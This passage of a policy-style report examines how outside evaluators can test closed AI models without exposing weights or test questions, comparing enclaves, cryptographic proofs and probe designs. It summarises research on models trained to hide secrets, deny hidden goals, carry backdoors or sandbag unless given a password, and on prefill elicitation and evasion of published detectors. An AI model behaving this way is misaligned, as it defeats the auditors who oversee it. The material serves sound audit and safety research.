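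The prototype was very slow. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They put 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to it:

| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
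| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Based on the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, running a model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The figure they give, 21.7 times, is for the processor without the enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Nearly all the slowdown comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself slowed the processor by only a tenth.

The compression is a bigger problem than the cost. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, an owner can compress the model inside an enclave, which certifies that the small version came from the large one. The owner can then have the small version audited and deploy the large one. But the certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. In Dardini and colleagues' translation models, the planted errors appeared only after compression. A backdoor might also work only in the uncompressed model, and this audit would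 miss it.

### What GPU enclaves changed

Enclaves now extend to GPUs, so this compromise is less often necessary. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can join an enclave on the main processor, with encrypted traffic between the two. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 percent and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a GPU version to have about a fivefold overhead, and wrote that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs.

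In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced speed by 1 to 3 percent. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 percent slower on four GPUs. Protection slowed standard software without adjustments by 30 to 40 percent, and training by 10 to 13 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in low figures, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

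The paper attributes the slow cases to the encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction the main processor sends to the GPU. In one test, producing each token took 181 instructions, and protection made this 2.41 times slower. When the software bundled the instructions in advance, the slowdown was only 4 percent. A detection probe that stops the model after each layer to copy out its activations would break up the bundle, so it would probably run well below the advertised speed. A probe whose calculation stays on the GPU could avoid most of this slowdown.

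Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough for roughly 700 billion weights at two bytes each. The largest models need several machines with encrypted links between them. Asad and Grunseid didn't test this setup, and Trask and colleagues list it as their next step.

### The first tests of a commercial model

The first trial involving an AI company did not protect anything valuable. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the nonprofit worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) in 2024 to test GPT-2, an open model, in an H100 enclave. The test used five rows from a public biology dataset, and the evaluators could see the model's architecture.

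In August 2026, Google announced two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, in which both sides had real secrets to protect. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

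Both tests used OpenMined's PySyft software in an enclave on Google's cloud. One side starts the enclave and pays for it, but that side's only special power is to switch it off. Both sides check the attestation report, and they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test while they write their code. They then upload the real weights, prompts and code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved the code, and it sends the result only to the recipients they agreed on.

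Approving code is awkward when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. These functions are basic operations, such as adding two matrices, that can't send data anywhere. The owner can therefore hide how it combines the operations, while the evaluator still knows that they can't leak the questions.

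This didn't fully work for Gemini. Google's code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to let some code run that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private keys. In addition, a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. This arrangement would give good protection to an evaluator that trusted Google to be honest but careless, but much less to one that suspected Google of wanting the questions.

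Both tests were also black-box, so they don't show that an owner would accept a tool that reads activations under the same conditions. AVERI's staff received the model's full answers and graded them, which reveals more than the single score in Attestable Audits. Because the prompts were secret, Google couldn't have watched them for signs of extraction. An owner that can't see the prompts has to limit the output in the code it approves before the test begins.

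Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does.

### Attacks on enclaves

Trask and colleagues reason that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break an enclave. Recent attacks suggest that someone who controls the machine may not need the chip maker's help:

- BadRAM, presented in 2025, used a memory module altered to report a false size, so that two addresses led to the same place in memory. This let the researchers tamper with AMD's enclaves and fake their attestation. AMD responded with a firmware update.
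- Battering RAM, from later in 2025, used a circuit board costing about $50 between the processor and its memory. The board behaved normally while the machine started and began redirecting data afterwards, which defeated the earlier fixes. It worked on both Intel and AMD enclaves.
- TEE.fail, published in October 2025, recorded encrypted traffic to modern DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the resulting patterns exposed secret signing keys. With these, the researchers could make an unprotected machine pass for an enclave, including one with NVIDIA's protected GPUs.
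- StackWarp, from January 2026, needed no access to the hardware. A malicious host could interfere with a program running inside an AMD enclave by exploiting a flaw in the processor, for which AMD issued patches.

These attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and nobody is known to have used them to steal a commercial model. Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to stop attacks on the wiring between processor and memory. Deterministic memory encryption is part of the hardware, so an update can't fix it the way it can fix a software flaw.

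The physical attacks make the machine's location important. In the Gemini tests, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and kept the servers in its own buildings. If the enclave had failed, the weights would still have been on Google's premises, but Google could have seen the questions the evaluators were hiding from it. On a neutral company's servers, a failure would expose both sides' secrets to that company. An attestation report normally identifies the chip and the software but not the building the machine is in, so the two sides have to settle that another way.

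Schnabl and colleagues point out that an auditor could repeat a test on enclaves from several makers, so an attacker would have to break all of them to produce a false result. But this puts the weights at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave would reveal them.

### Proofs and computation on hidden data

Cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that ties the owner to them without revealing them. The owner then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

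Such proofs are still far too slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation. One of the most capable systems, zkLLM, handles models with up to 13 billion weights and needs about 15 minutes per proof. The bank's 10,000 prompts would take about 104 days. The owner also usually runs the test itself, so it sees every question. A proof would catch an owner that switched models after publishing the commitment, but not one that had trained its model on the questions beforehand.

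Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check that takes milliseconds. The owner commits to all the activations from one run. The checker picks an output at random and follows a random path back through the network to the input, testing at each step whether the activation a_j equals φ(Σ w_ij·a_i), where the w_ij are the weights leading into that neuron and φ is the network's nonlinear function. In their experiments, a substantially different model never passed. But the guarantee doesn't cover a model that behaves almost the same, as most backdoored models do. The checker also sees the weights leading into every neuron on the path and could collect more with every run, so the check isn't zero-knowledge.

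Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would protect both sides. The evaluator could encrypt its prompts, the owner could run the model on them, and only the evaluator could read the answers. The owner would learn nothing about the test, and the evaluator would learn only what the answers reveal about the weights. However, Bicakci estimates that current methods are several orders of magnitude away from practical use on language models. Even if they were only a thousand times slower than normal, a one-hour scan would take about six weeks. The evaluator would also need separate proof that the owner had used the right model.

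Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares. The number 7, for example, could become 52 for one party and −45 for the other. Each party can add its shares alone, but the parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret numbers, and a language model performs billions of these multiplications per token.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to split the weights. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) divides each weight matrix into W = C + D. The owner keeps C, a small part that holds the most important directions, and gives D to an untrusted computer that does most of the computation. That computer could eventually solve for W if it received the activations a, so the owner adds a list of random numbers r and sends a + r, which looks like noise. The computer returns D(a + r), and the owner subtracts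 Dr, computed in advance, and adds Ca to get Wa.

The proof that D's holder learns nothing more from the exchange is strong, but it assumes that D alone is of little use to a thief, and the method for choosing D is a heuristic. The protocol also gives both parties the model's input, so an evaluator can't use it to hide a test from the owner. A probe on the untrusted computer could read only masked activations. The protocol suits an owner that wants to run its model on cheap hardware better than it suits an evaluator that wants to inspect the model.

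In theory, an owner could avoid all this by obfuscating the model so that others could run it without being able to read it. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating a program that performs a simple AND operation on 32 bits would take 23.5 minutes, and that the result would fill 11.6 GB and take 77 seconds to run.

### What each side has to trust

| Arrangement | What the owner has to trust | What the evaluator has to trust | Can the owner see the test? | Use on closed commercial models |
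|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | its limits on queries and outputs | the owner | yes | routine |
| Approved analyses through an interface | its own review of the code | the owner | yes | no white-box pilot as of January 2026 |
| Guarded room | the visitors and the guards | the owner, unless it brings its own computer | usually | no white-box pilot as of January 2026 |
| Enclave | the chip maker, the machine's host and the approved code | the same | no | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in two black-box tests |
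| Zero-knowledge proof | the mathematics | the mathematics | usually | none known |
| Homomorphic encryption | the mathematics and its limits on outputs | the mathematics, plus proof of which model ran | no | none known |

The January 2026 date comes from Charnock and colleagues. Trask and colleagues later wrote that some evaluators get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people close to the owner, such as its employees. The two accounts are compatible if "external" excludes such people.

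Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary, which needs no new technology. The intermediary would receive the model and the test, run the test, and tell each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would depend on the intermediary's honesty and security, and the owner would still have to hand over the weights.

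## How should a third-party detection tool be designed?

A tool that needs little access to a model is easier to run safely under any of these arrangements, so developers have to decide early whether their tool must read the model's internals or can work from text alone.

### Does the task need internals?

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to keep three kinds of secret. Taboo models gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another model followed an instruction hidden in the prompt using Base64, a simple encoding, and refused to reveal it. The gender models gave advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, which was told what kind of secret to look for, then tried to guess it from the evidence each elicitation technique produced.

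The best techniques used only text. In a prefill attack, the tester starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. The tester can also have the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret seems to have less effect. These techniques uncovered the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time. No technique worked well on Taboo.

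Techniques that read activations also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of the secret. An earlier draft of the paper had better white-box results on Taboo, but the researchers later realised that they had trained those models on too narrow a set of examples, which made the secret unrealistically easy to read.

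*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) improved on these white-box results. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. The oracle named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box technique, and found the hidden instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. It matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three secrets. The exception must be the hidden instruction, which prefilling found more than 90 percent of the time.

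An oracle is awkward for a third party to build because it is a fine-tuned version of the model it examines. The tool maker needs either the weights or an owner willing to do the training, which took 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights. An oracle's answers are also often wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. MINT Lab's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes tests by Fornasiere and colleagues on models fixated on Italian food or on military submarines. An oracle built from either model tended to miss that model's own fixation, though it caught the other model's. If the owner has no clean version of the model to build from, the oracle could miss the fault it is supposed to find.

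A larger comparison, *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), covers 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best added tool raised this to 58 percent by using a second language model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, without the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

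White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. Some of these tools misled the agent. For example, steering the models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have. All 56 models came from the same base model and had narrow, deliberately planted behaviours, so the ranking of tools might differ for faults that arise by accident.

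The case for probes is stronger when the tool has to judge whether a particular statement is a lie, but even there, early results were poor. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to deny things that they openly acknowledged in their reasoning. Detectors based on activations or log-probabilities had scored 81 to 85 percent when a prompt told a model to lie, but they scored only 50 to 65 percent on the trained lies, where 50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning scored 82 percent, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that appeared in the reasoning.

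Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with a larger training set, reaching AUROCs above 90 percent on five of eight models with hidden goals. But they also tested a simpler method, which compared the log-probabilities of two prepared replies, one admitting the lie and one denying it. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 91.3 percent, slightly higher than the 90.8 percent for one of their strongest probes.

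The results so far, with different measures in different rows, are:

| Task and measure | Text or log-probabilities | Internals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden instruction (success rate) | over 90% | 59% |
| Finding a secret word (success rate) | at most about 21% | 21% |
| Finding one of 14 hidden behaviours (success rate) | 58% | below 52% |
| Recognising trained lies, June 2026 (balanced accuracy) | 82%, from the reasoning | 65% |
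| Recognising denials of a hidden goal, October 2026 (median AUROC) | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Recognising sabotage by an agent, October 2026 (AUROC) | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The last row understates the advantage of probes. When thresholds were set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a language model reading the agent's actions. Probes also need much less compute. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that, on Chinese models that conceal politically sensitive facts, probes did about as well as a language model acting as a lie detector, while using less compute.

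*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that white-box access has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript is enough to determine the answer. A model's written reasoning is often enough. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), text-only audits succeeded more often on models that stated their hidden bias in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

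A tool maker should first try using the model's text output, including prefilled replies, and then the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". A probe is worth requesting if those methods fail, or if monitoring all the text with a language model would cost too much. The probe also needs a specific target, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes fitted with a standard set of prompts did poorly across varied kinds of deception.

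### Asking for less and running it safely

The tool maker should compare designs by what data reaches its own computers, and ask for the one that releases the least while still letting the tool work. That isn't always the design with black-box access. Reading a model's raw reasoning counts as black-box access, but raw reasoning is what people trying to copy a model through distillation most want. A probe needs access to the model's internals, but if it runs on the owner's machines, it can release just a single number.

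The tool should run where the model is kept, so that the owner doesn't have to send the model out. An owner can delete a program after a test, but it can't be sure of getting back every copy of a model it has shared. EleutherAI describes a test of a developer's private training data that took this approach. The evaluator prepared its analysis on mock data, and the analysis then ran on the real data.

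The tool maker and the model owner should exchange only files that hold just data, such as safetensors. Python programmers often save a fitted classifier as a pickle, so a tool maker might send its probe in this form, which can run code when the owner opens it. The probe's coefficients are a list of numbers, so they fit easily into a safer format.

The tool should run on a read-only copy of the model, without a network connection or credentials for other systems. A malicious library could still corrupt the result, but it couldn't send out the weights or change the model that customers use. These restrictions make some tools harder to build. The agent in *AuditBench*, for example, was Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally runs on an outside company's servers. An offline version would need an open model on the same machine, and the tool maker would have to measure how much worse it performs.

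The tool's report should contain totals in a fixed format. If a tool reports how many of 500 answers it flagged on each of 20 topics, those 20 numbers carry at most about 180 bits, too few for a 256-bit encryption key. A second report could carry the rest of the key, so any limit on the tool's output has to cover all runs together. Owners can also enforce a limit outside the tool. Anthropic says it may add a further cap on data leaving servers that hold readable weights.

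Reviewing the tool's source code is of little use if the tool maker delivers a different program. The tool maker should publish the code and build instructions, so that the owner can compile the code and check that the result has the same hash as the delivered program. The attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM are also a reason to use few libraries and specify the exact version of each by its hash. A fitted linear probe only multiplies and adds numbers, so it needs very little outside code.

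The test's findings need protection too, because they may include a working trigger or jailbreak. The tool maker should encrypt them, limit who can read them and agree on a deletion date with the owner before the test. The owner should issue credentials that expire automatically when the test ends. A reminder to close the account isn't enough, because a key can go unrevoked, as LiteLLM's did.

### Who is responsible for which controls?

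Hurel and colleagues list controls for every risk in their framework except model manipulation. They make the owner responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for all the contractual ones. Both sides also share responsibility for the procedural controls, except those against capability reconstruction, which the owner handles alone.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
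|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | watermarked outputs, enclaves, environments that block exports | access only for the evaluation, session logs, rules for storing transcripts, staff screening | protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | separated components, differential privacy, an API limited to the task | need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | non-compete clauses, a ban on logging data for distillation |
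| Jailbreak | isolated fine-tuning, restricted access to the human-feedback training components | coordinated disclosure, time limits on attack testing | responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | access tiers by clearance or scope | vetting, coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities | a deadline in hours for reporting such capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
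| Accidental exposure | enclaves, data-loss prevention, secure handling | training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | incident notification, joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | multifactor authentication, hardware keys, minimal permissions | training, monitoring for anomalies | breach notification, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | automatic expiry of credentials | regular access checks, a checklist for ending access | end dates, termination procedures, a search for dormant accounts |

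The owner can require hardware keys for its own systems but can't secure the tool maker's server, so a tool maker that receives activations needs most of the same technical controls. The list also omits protections for the tool's own code, such as reproducible builds or safe file formats, and the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM suggest that this is a serious gap.

Hurel and colleagues knew of no shared international standard for this kind of access when they published in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

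### A deception probe, built three ways

Suppose the bank hires a tool maker to find out whether a closed model lies about any of 20 topics. The model has 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192. The tool asks 500 questions on each topic and checks every answer with the follow-up question, two prepared replies and six-layer probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

Someone must first fit the probe to the owner's model. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released a suitable dataset and used about 153,000 of its transcripts for training. Each transcript contains enough information to tell whether its last statement is false, so the same labels work for any competent model. The tool maker can therefore send the owner text for fitting the probe instead of asking for activations.

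#### As a hosted service

In this version, the owner runs the model and uploads activations to the tool maker, which fits the probe and returns the scores. If each follow-up exchange has 15 tokens, the 10,000 answers produce about 30 GB of activations and the fitting produces another 226 GB, for a total nearly twice the size of the weights. The tool maker learns the model's width, and the activations could help it train an imitation, though it can't easily solve for the weights from them.

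A probe that reads only the last token would reduce the total to about 17 GB. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, on most large models, such probes scored up to five points of AUROC lower than probes that read more tokens. On Kimi K3, last-token probes reached only 89 to 94 percent, compared with 98 percent for the others.

The tool maker can keep its fitted probe secret, but the owner sees every question. The scores measure only how the probe responded to the activations it received, and the tool maker has no way to tell whether those activations came from another model.

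#### As a program the owner runs

In this design, the tool maker sends its code, the training transcripts and the questions. The owner fits the probe, runs the test offline and returns 20 counts. This exposes almost nothing about the model if the owner has properly isolated the outside code.

The tool maker gives up much more, because the owner can read the whole test, repeat it until the result looks good, or train the model to pass. New questions each time make training on old ones less useful, but the owner still controls the run. The result is useful to an owner that wants to find its own model's faults, but the bank can trust it only as far as it trusts the owner.

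#### As a program in an enclave

The owner uploads the weights to an enclave, the tool maker uploads the questions, and both approve the code. The enclave fits the probe, runs the test, deletes the probe and signs the 20 counts together with hashes of the weights, code and questions. The model's 140 GB of weights would fit on a single GPU of the kind Asad and Grunseid tested.

The owner reveals the model's architecture, and would also lose the weights if someone broke the enclave. The tool maker reveals the code it submits for approval but keeps the questions private. The bank can check that a particular weight file produced these counts, but not that the owner serves customers from that file. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, verifiable inference would let users check this, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights.

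The known enclave tests of a closed commercial model were black-box, so this version combines parts that have worked separately.

| Version | What the owner exposes | What the tool maker exposes | What the result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | up to 256 GB of activations | the questions and training transcripts | that the activations it received give these scores |
| Program run by the owner | 20 counts, and a machine that runs outside code | the questions, transcripts, code and fitted probe | little to anyone who distrusts the owner |
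| Program in an enclave | 20 counts and the architecture, plus the weights if the enclave fails | the approved code, plus the questions if the enclave fails | that this weight file, code and set of questions gave these counts |

#### What the counts would mean

Even a correctly signed count can't show that the model is honest. A probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues flagged 94 percent of the lies and 2 percent of the honest answers from one model with a hidden goal. At those rates, a completely honest model would get about 200 flags on the bank's 10,000 questions. A model that lied 100 times would get about 292, with only 94 of them for real lies.

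That difference depends on the 2 percent figure. If the probe wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest answers to the bank's questions, an honest model would get 300 flags. Cooney and colleagues found such an error in earlier research, where a probe's threshold had been set incorrectly. Correcting it cut the share of lies that the probe caught from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent. The tool should therefore include questions that the model has no reason to lie about, and use the answers to measure the false-alarm rate during the test.

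Counting flags by topic also helps. If all 100 lies concerned one topic, that topic would get about 102 flags, compared with ten for an honest model. A small error in the threshold couldn't cause a difference that large.

The system prompt also affects what the probe detects. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model in this example to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the model's denials. The model behaved normally towards free customers, so its denials may not have been lies in that setting. But a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the hidden goal. The bank should run the tool with the same system prompts the model has when staff and customers use it.

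### Where the rules conflict

Reporting only totals protects the model but makes a finding hard to check. If one topic gets 102 flags, the bank can't read the answers to see whether they are lies, and the owner can say that the probe reacted to an odd writing style. The two sides could agree to keep the flagged answers encrypted on the owner's premises and put a hash of them in the report. In a dispute, a reviewer they both accept could read the answers there. They would have to postpone deleting the answers until the deadline for disputes had passed.

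Published code lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also lets an owner train a model to evade the tool, as the test of Khilar's method showed. The tool maker can publish the code and keep the questions secret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises a similar proposal from its Canadian counterpart, in which evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Keeping the questions secret helps little if the owner runs the program, because the owner can then read them.

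A read-only copy rules out fine-tuning, which is sometimes the best test available. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. They classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that lacked this behavior. The builders had given the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false alarms in the probes.

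Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly. But an owner who wants to know what a model can do needs its full score more than they need to know whether it was underperforming. That owner can relax the rule and let the tool fine-tune a disposable copy.

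Tests must be repeated because owners update their models often and a result applies only to the weights that the tool examined. The owner can issue new credentials for each version and let them expire when that test ends. A permanent account would make repeat tests easier, but anyone who stole its credentials would have indefinite access.

Enclaves make it harder to keep the tool's code small, because they need software for attestation, encrypted uploads and approval by both sides. A cautious owner that only wants to examine its own model is better off running a short program offline. The extra code is easier to justify when the bank, or anyone else who doesn't trust the owner, has to rely on the result.

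## Do these risks justify refusing access?

An owner that refuses all outside access to its model avoids all the risks of a detection tool, but the owner and everyone else who relies on the model miss out on whatever the tool would have found. Whether refusal is reasonable depends on what the outsider wants to do, how well the owner can contain that work, and how much the owner's own tests would miss.

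### The case for refusing

An owner can cancel a stolen password but can't get back a file that strangers have copied. Once LLaMA's weights were on BitTorrent, Meta could not retrieve the copies.

The damage may also go far beyond the company. A thief with the weights can remove the safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning, and the owner can't block requests or close accounts as it could with a hosted model. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most capable models commit to protecting those models from theft until they delete or publish the weights. The commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. That exemption is a sensible limit on the public-safety argument, because stealing such a model hurts its owner but gives criminals little that they couldn't get for free.

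Evaluators are an attractive target. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools that the leading developers have. An organisation short of engineers probably can't match a large laboratory's security, although there seems to be no published comparison. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If ten evaluators each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing a model in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be 9.6 percent.

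The field is small enough that the same people test rival models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A tester who has learned how one company builds its safety filters will still know this when working with a competitor. Some refusals may also have a legal basis. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law can prevent a company from sharing training data, and that export controls can prevent it from showing certain information to foreign nationals.

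### The case for access

Casper and colleagues argue that owners can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level of practices they already accept by combining controlled interfaces and guarded rooms with the legal protections used in finance. Financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts. They sign confidentiality agreements, and in the United States they must also follow common professional standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and regulators enforce these requirements.

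Charnock and colleagues agree that safeguards from other industries can probably control the risks. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This is good evidence about the shallow access that companies have volunteered, but weak evidence about deeper access.

Another argument against refusing access is that shallow tests miss dangers. In experiments by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered almost none of the biology knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, while tampering with the model recovered nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues point out that outsiders who see only a model's answers can't test it separately from its filters, and that a finite number of queries can reveal faults but can't prove there are none. A weak audit can also mislead the public into trusting a system that doesn't deserve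 it.

One example from Casper and colleagues is less convincing. To test whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics, they suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's internals if the user said they were conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably isn't adapting. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's activations almost always differ between different prompts, so a sufficiently powerful classifier should nearly always succeed, even on a model that treats everyone alike. A simple classifier may fail just because the information is stored in a form it can't read.

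The experiments on models with planted secrets also showed that text-only methods often work as well as reading activations. The case for deep access is therefore strongest for tests of dangerous capabilities, where fine-tuning makes a large difference, and weaker for many tests of hidden behaviour.

Auditors can learn a lot without access to the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to documentation, training data, source code and the results of the company's own tests. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child sexual abuse material that others had overlooked. Outside-the-box access may expose trade secrets, but it can't give anyone a working copy of the model.

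The supporters of access have a stake in it. Stephen Casper is an author of all three of these papers, and two of them have co-authors from Apollo Research, which would get the access they recommend. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent papers would be.

### What refusal has to be compared with

Suppose that deeper access raises the chance of theft by q and the chance of finding a serious fault in time by d. Let T be the harm from a theft, F the harm from an undiscovered fault, and C the cost of running the test. Access is worthwhile if

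d·F > q·T + C.

Nobody has reliable values for q or d, so we can't use the formula to decide a particular case. It does show why "the weights might leak" is an incomplete argument. If the owner can run the tool offline on its own machines and release only 20 counts, q is tiny while d may be almost unchanged. The risk of a leak can therefore justify refusing to send out the weights without justifying a refusal to run this test.

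The formula also shows why owners and the public may disagree even when both are honest. The owner bears C and the commercial part of T, but much of F falls on other people. An owner that counts only its own losses will refuse some tests that are worthwhile for society.

### Are outside testers like employees?

Casper and colleagues think that legal enforcement could make auditors about as safe as a developer's employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk in one respect, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, who bring their know-how with them. But Casper and colleagues concede that without outside laws, a company may be less able to enforce its rules on auditors than on its own staff.

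Comparing auditors with employees works well when the auditor sits in the owner's building and uses the owner's computer. If 200 employees can reach a model's weights all year and five auditors get the same access for one month, the auditors add five person-months of access to the employees' 2,400, an increase of 0.2 percent. The auditors would double the risk of theft only if each were 480 times as likely as an employee to steal the model in a given month.

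Comparing evaluators to employees works badly once the model is on the evaluator's own server. Intruders then have a second place to attack, and even if few people use that server, the risk depends on how well the evaluator protects it. The owner can't monitor the machine or dismiss the person who runs it. An evaluator's files may also contain unusually many working jailbreaks, which most employees never see.

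Being no riskier than employees is also a low standard if employees are already a serious risk. The person who helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. An owner that has cut its own staff's access in response to such cases can fairly cut outsiders' access too. An owner is less credible if it lets hundreds of employees and contractors use a model freely but says five auditors in a guarded room are too dangerous.

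### Telling a security reason from a pretext

Owners have commercial reasons for secrecy unrelated to theft. An audit may reveal that a model performs poorly or that its developer manages risks carelessly, which could damage the company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

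But secrecy isn't always the more profitable choice. Brundage and colleagues argue that a good audit helps a developer get insurance and sell to governments and regulated industries. We therefore can't infer an owner's motives from a refusal alone.

An owner's other behaviour is better evidence of whether it is refusing access because it fears theft. An owner with that worry should be willing to discuss a safer version of the test and able to say which part of the request is dangerous. Fear of theft is a poor explanation if the owner also rejects the guarded room, the enclave and the offline program, or if it refuses evaluators something that ordinary customers can buy, such as fine-tuning through an API. Limits on publishing also help reveal an owner's motives. It can reasonably remove trade secrets and working jailbreaks from a report, but deleting an embarrassing score protects only its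 reputation.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do when they can't get the evidence they need. A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden problem when companies with nothing to hide rarely refuse. Suppose that 20 percent of companies have a serious problem to hide, and that 80 percent of those refuse a certain test. If 60 percent of the other companies also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden problem only from 20 to 25 percent. If offering to run the test in a secure room cuts refusals among those other companies to 20 percent, a refusal raises the chance to 50 percent. Security is therefore a less convincing reason to refuse when a safer way of testing is available.

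A company with a real security problem may be unable to explain it in public. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers challenge particular access requests and having someone else decide. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation for the same purpose.

### What outsiders get in practice

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. A few got a model early, often for days and rarely for more than a few weeks. Evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a model was trained. Companies that showed evaluators a model's raw reasoning tended to share only selected examples.

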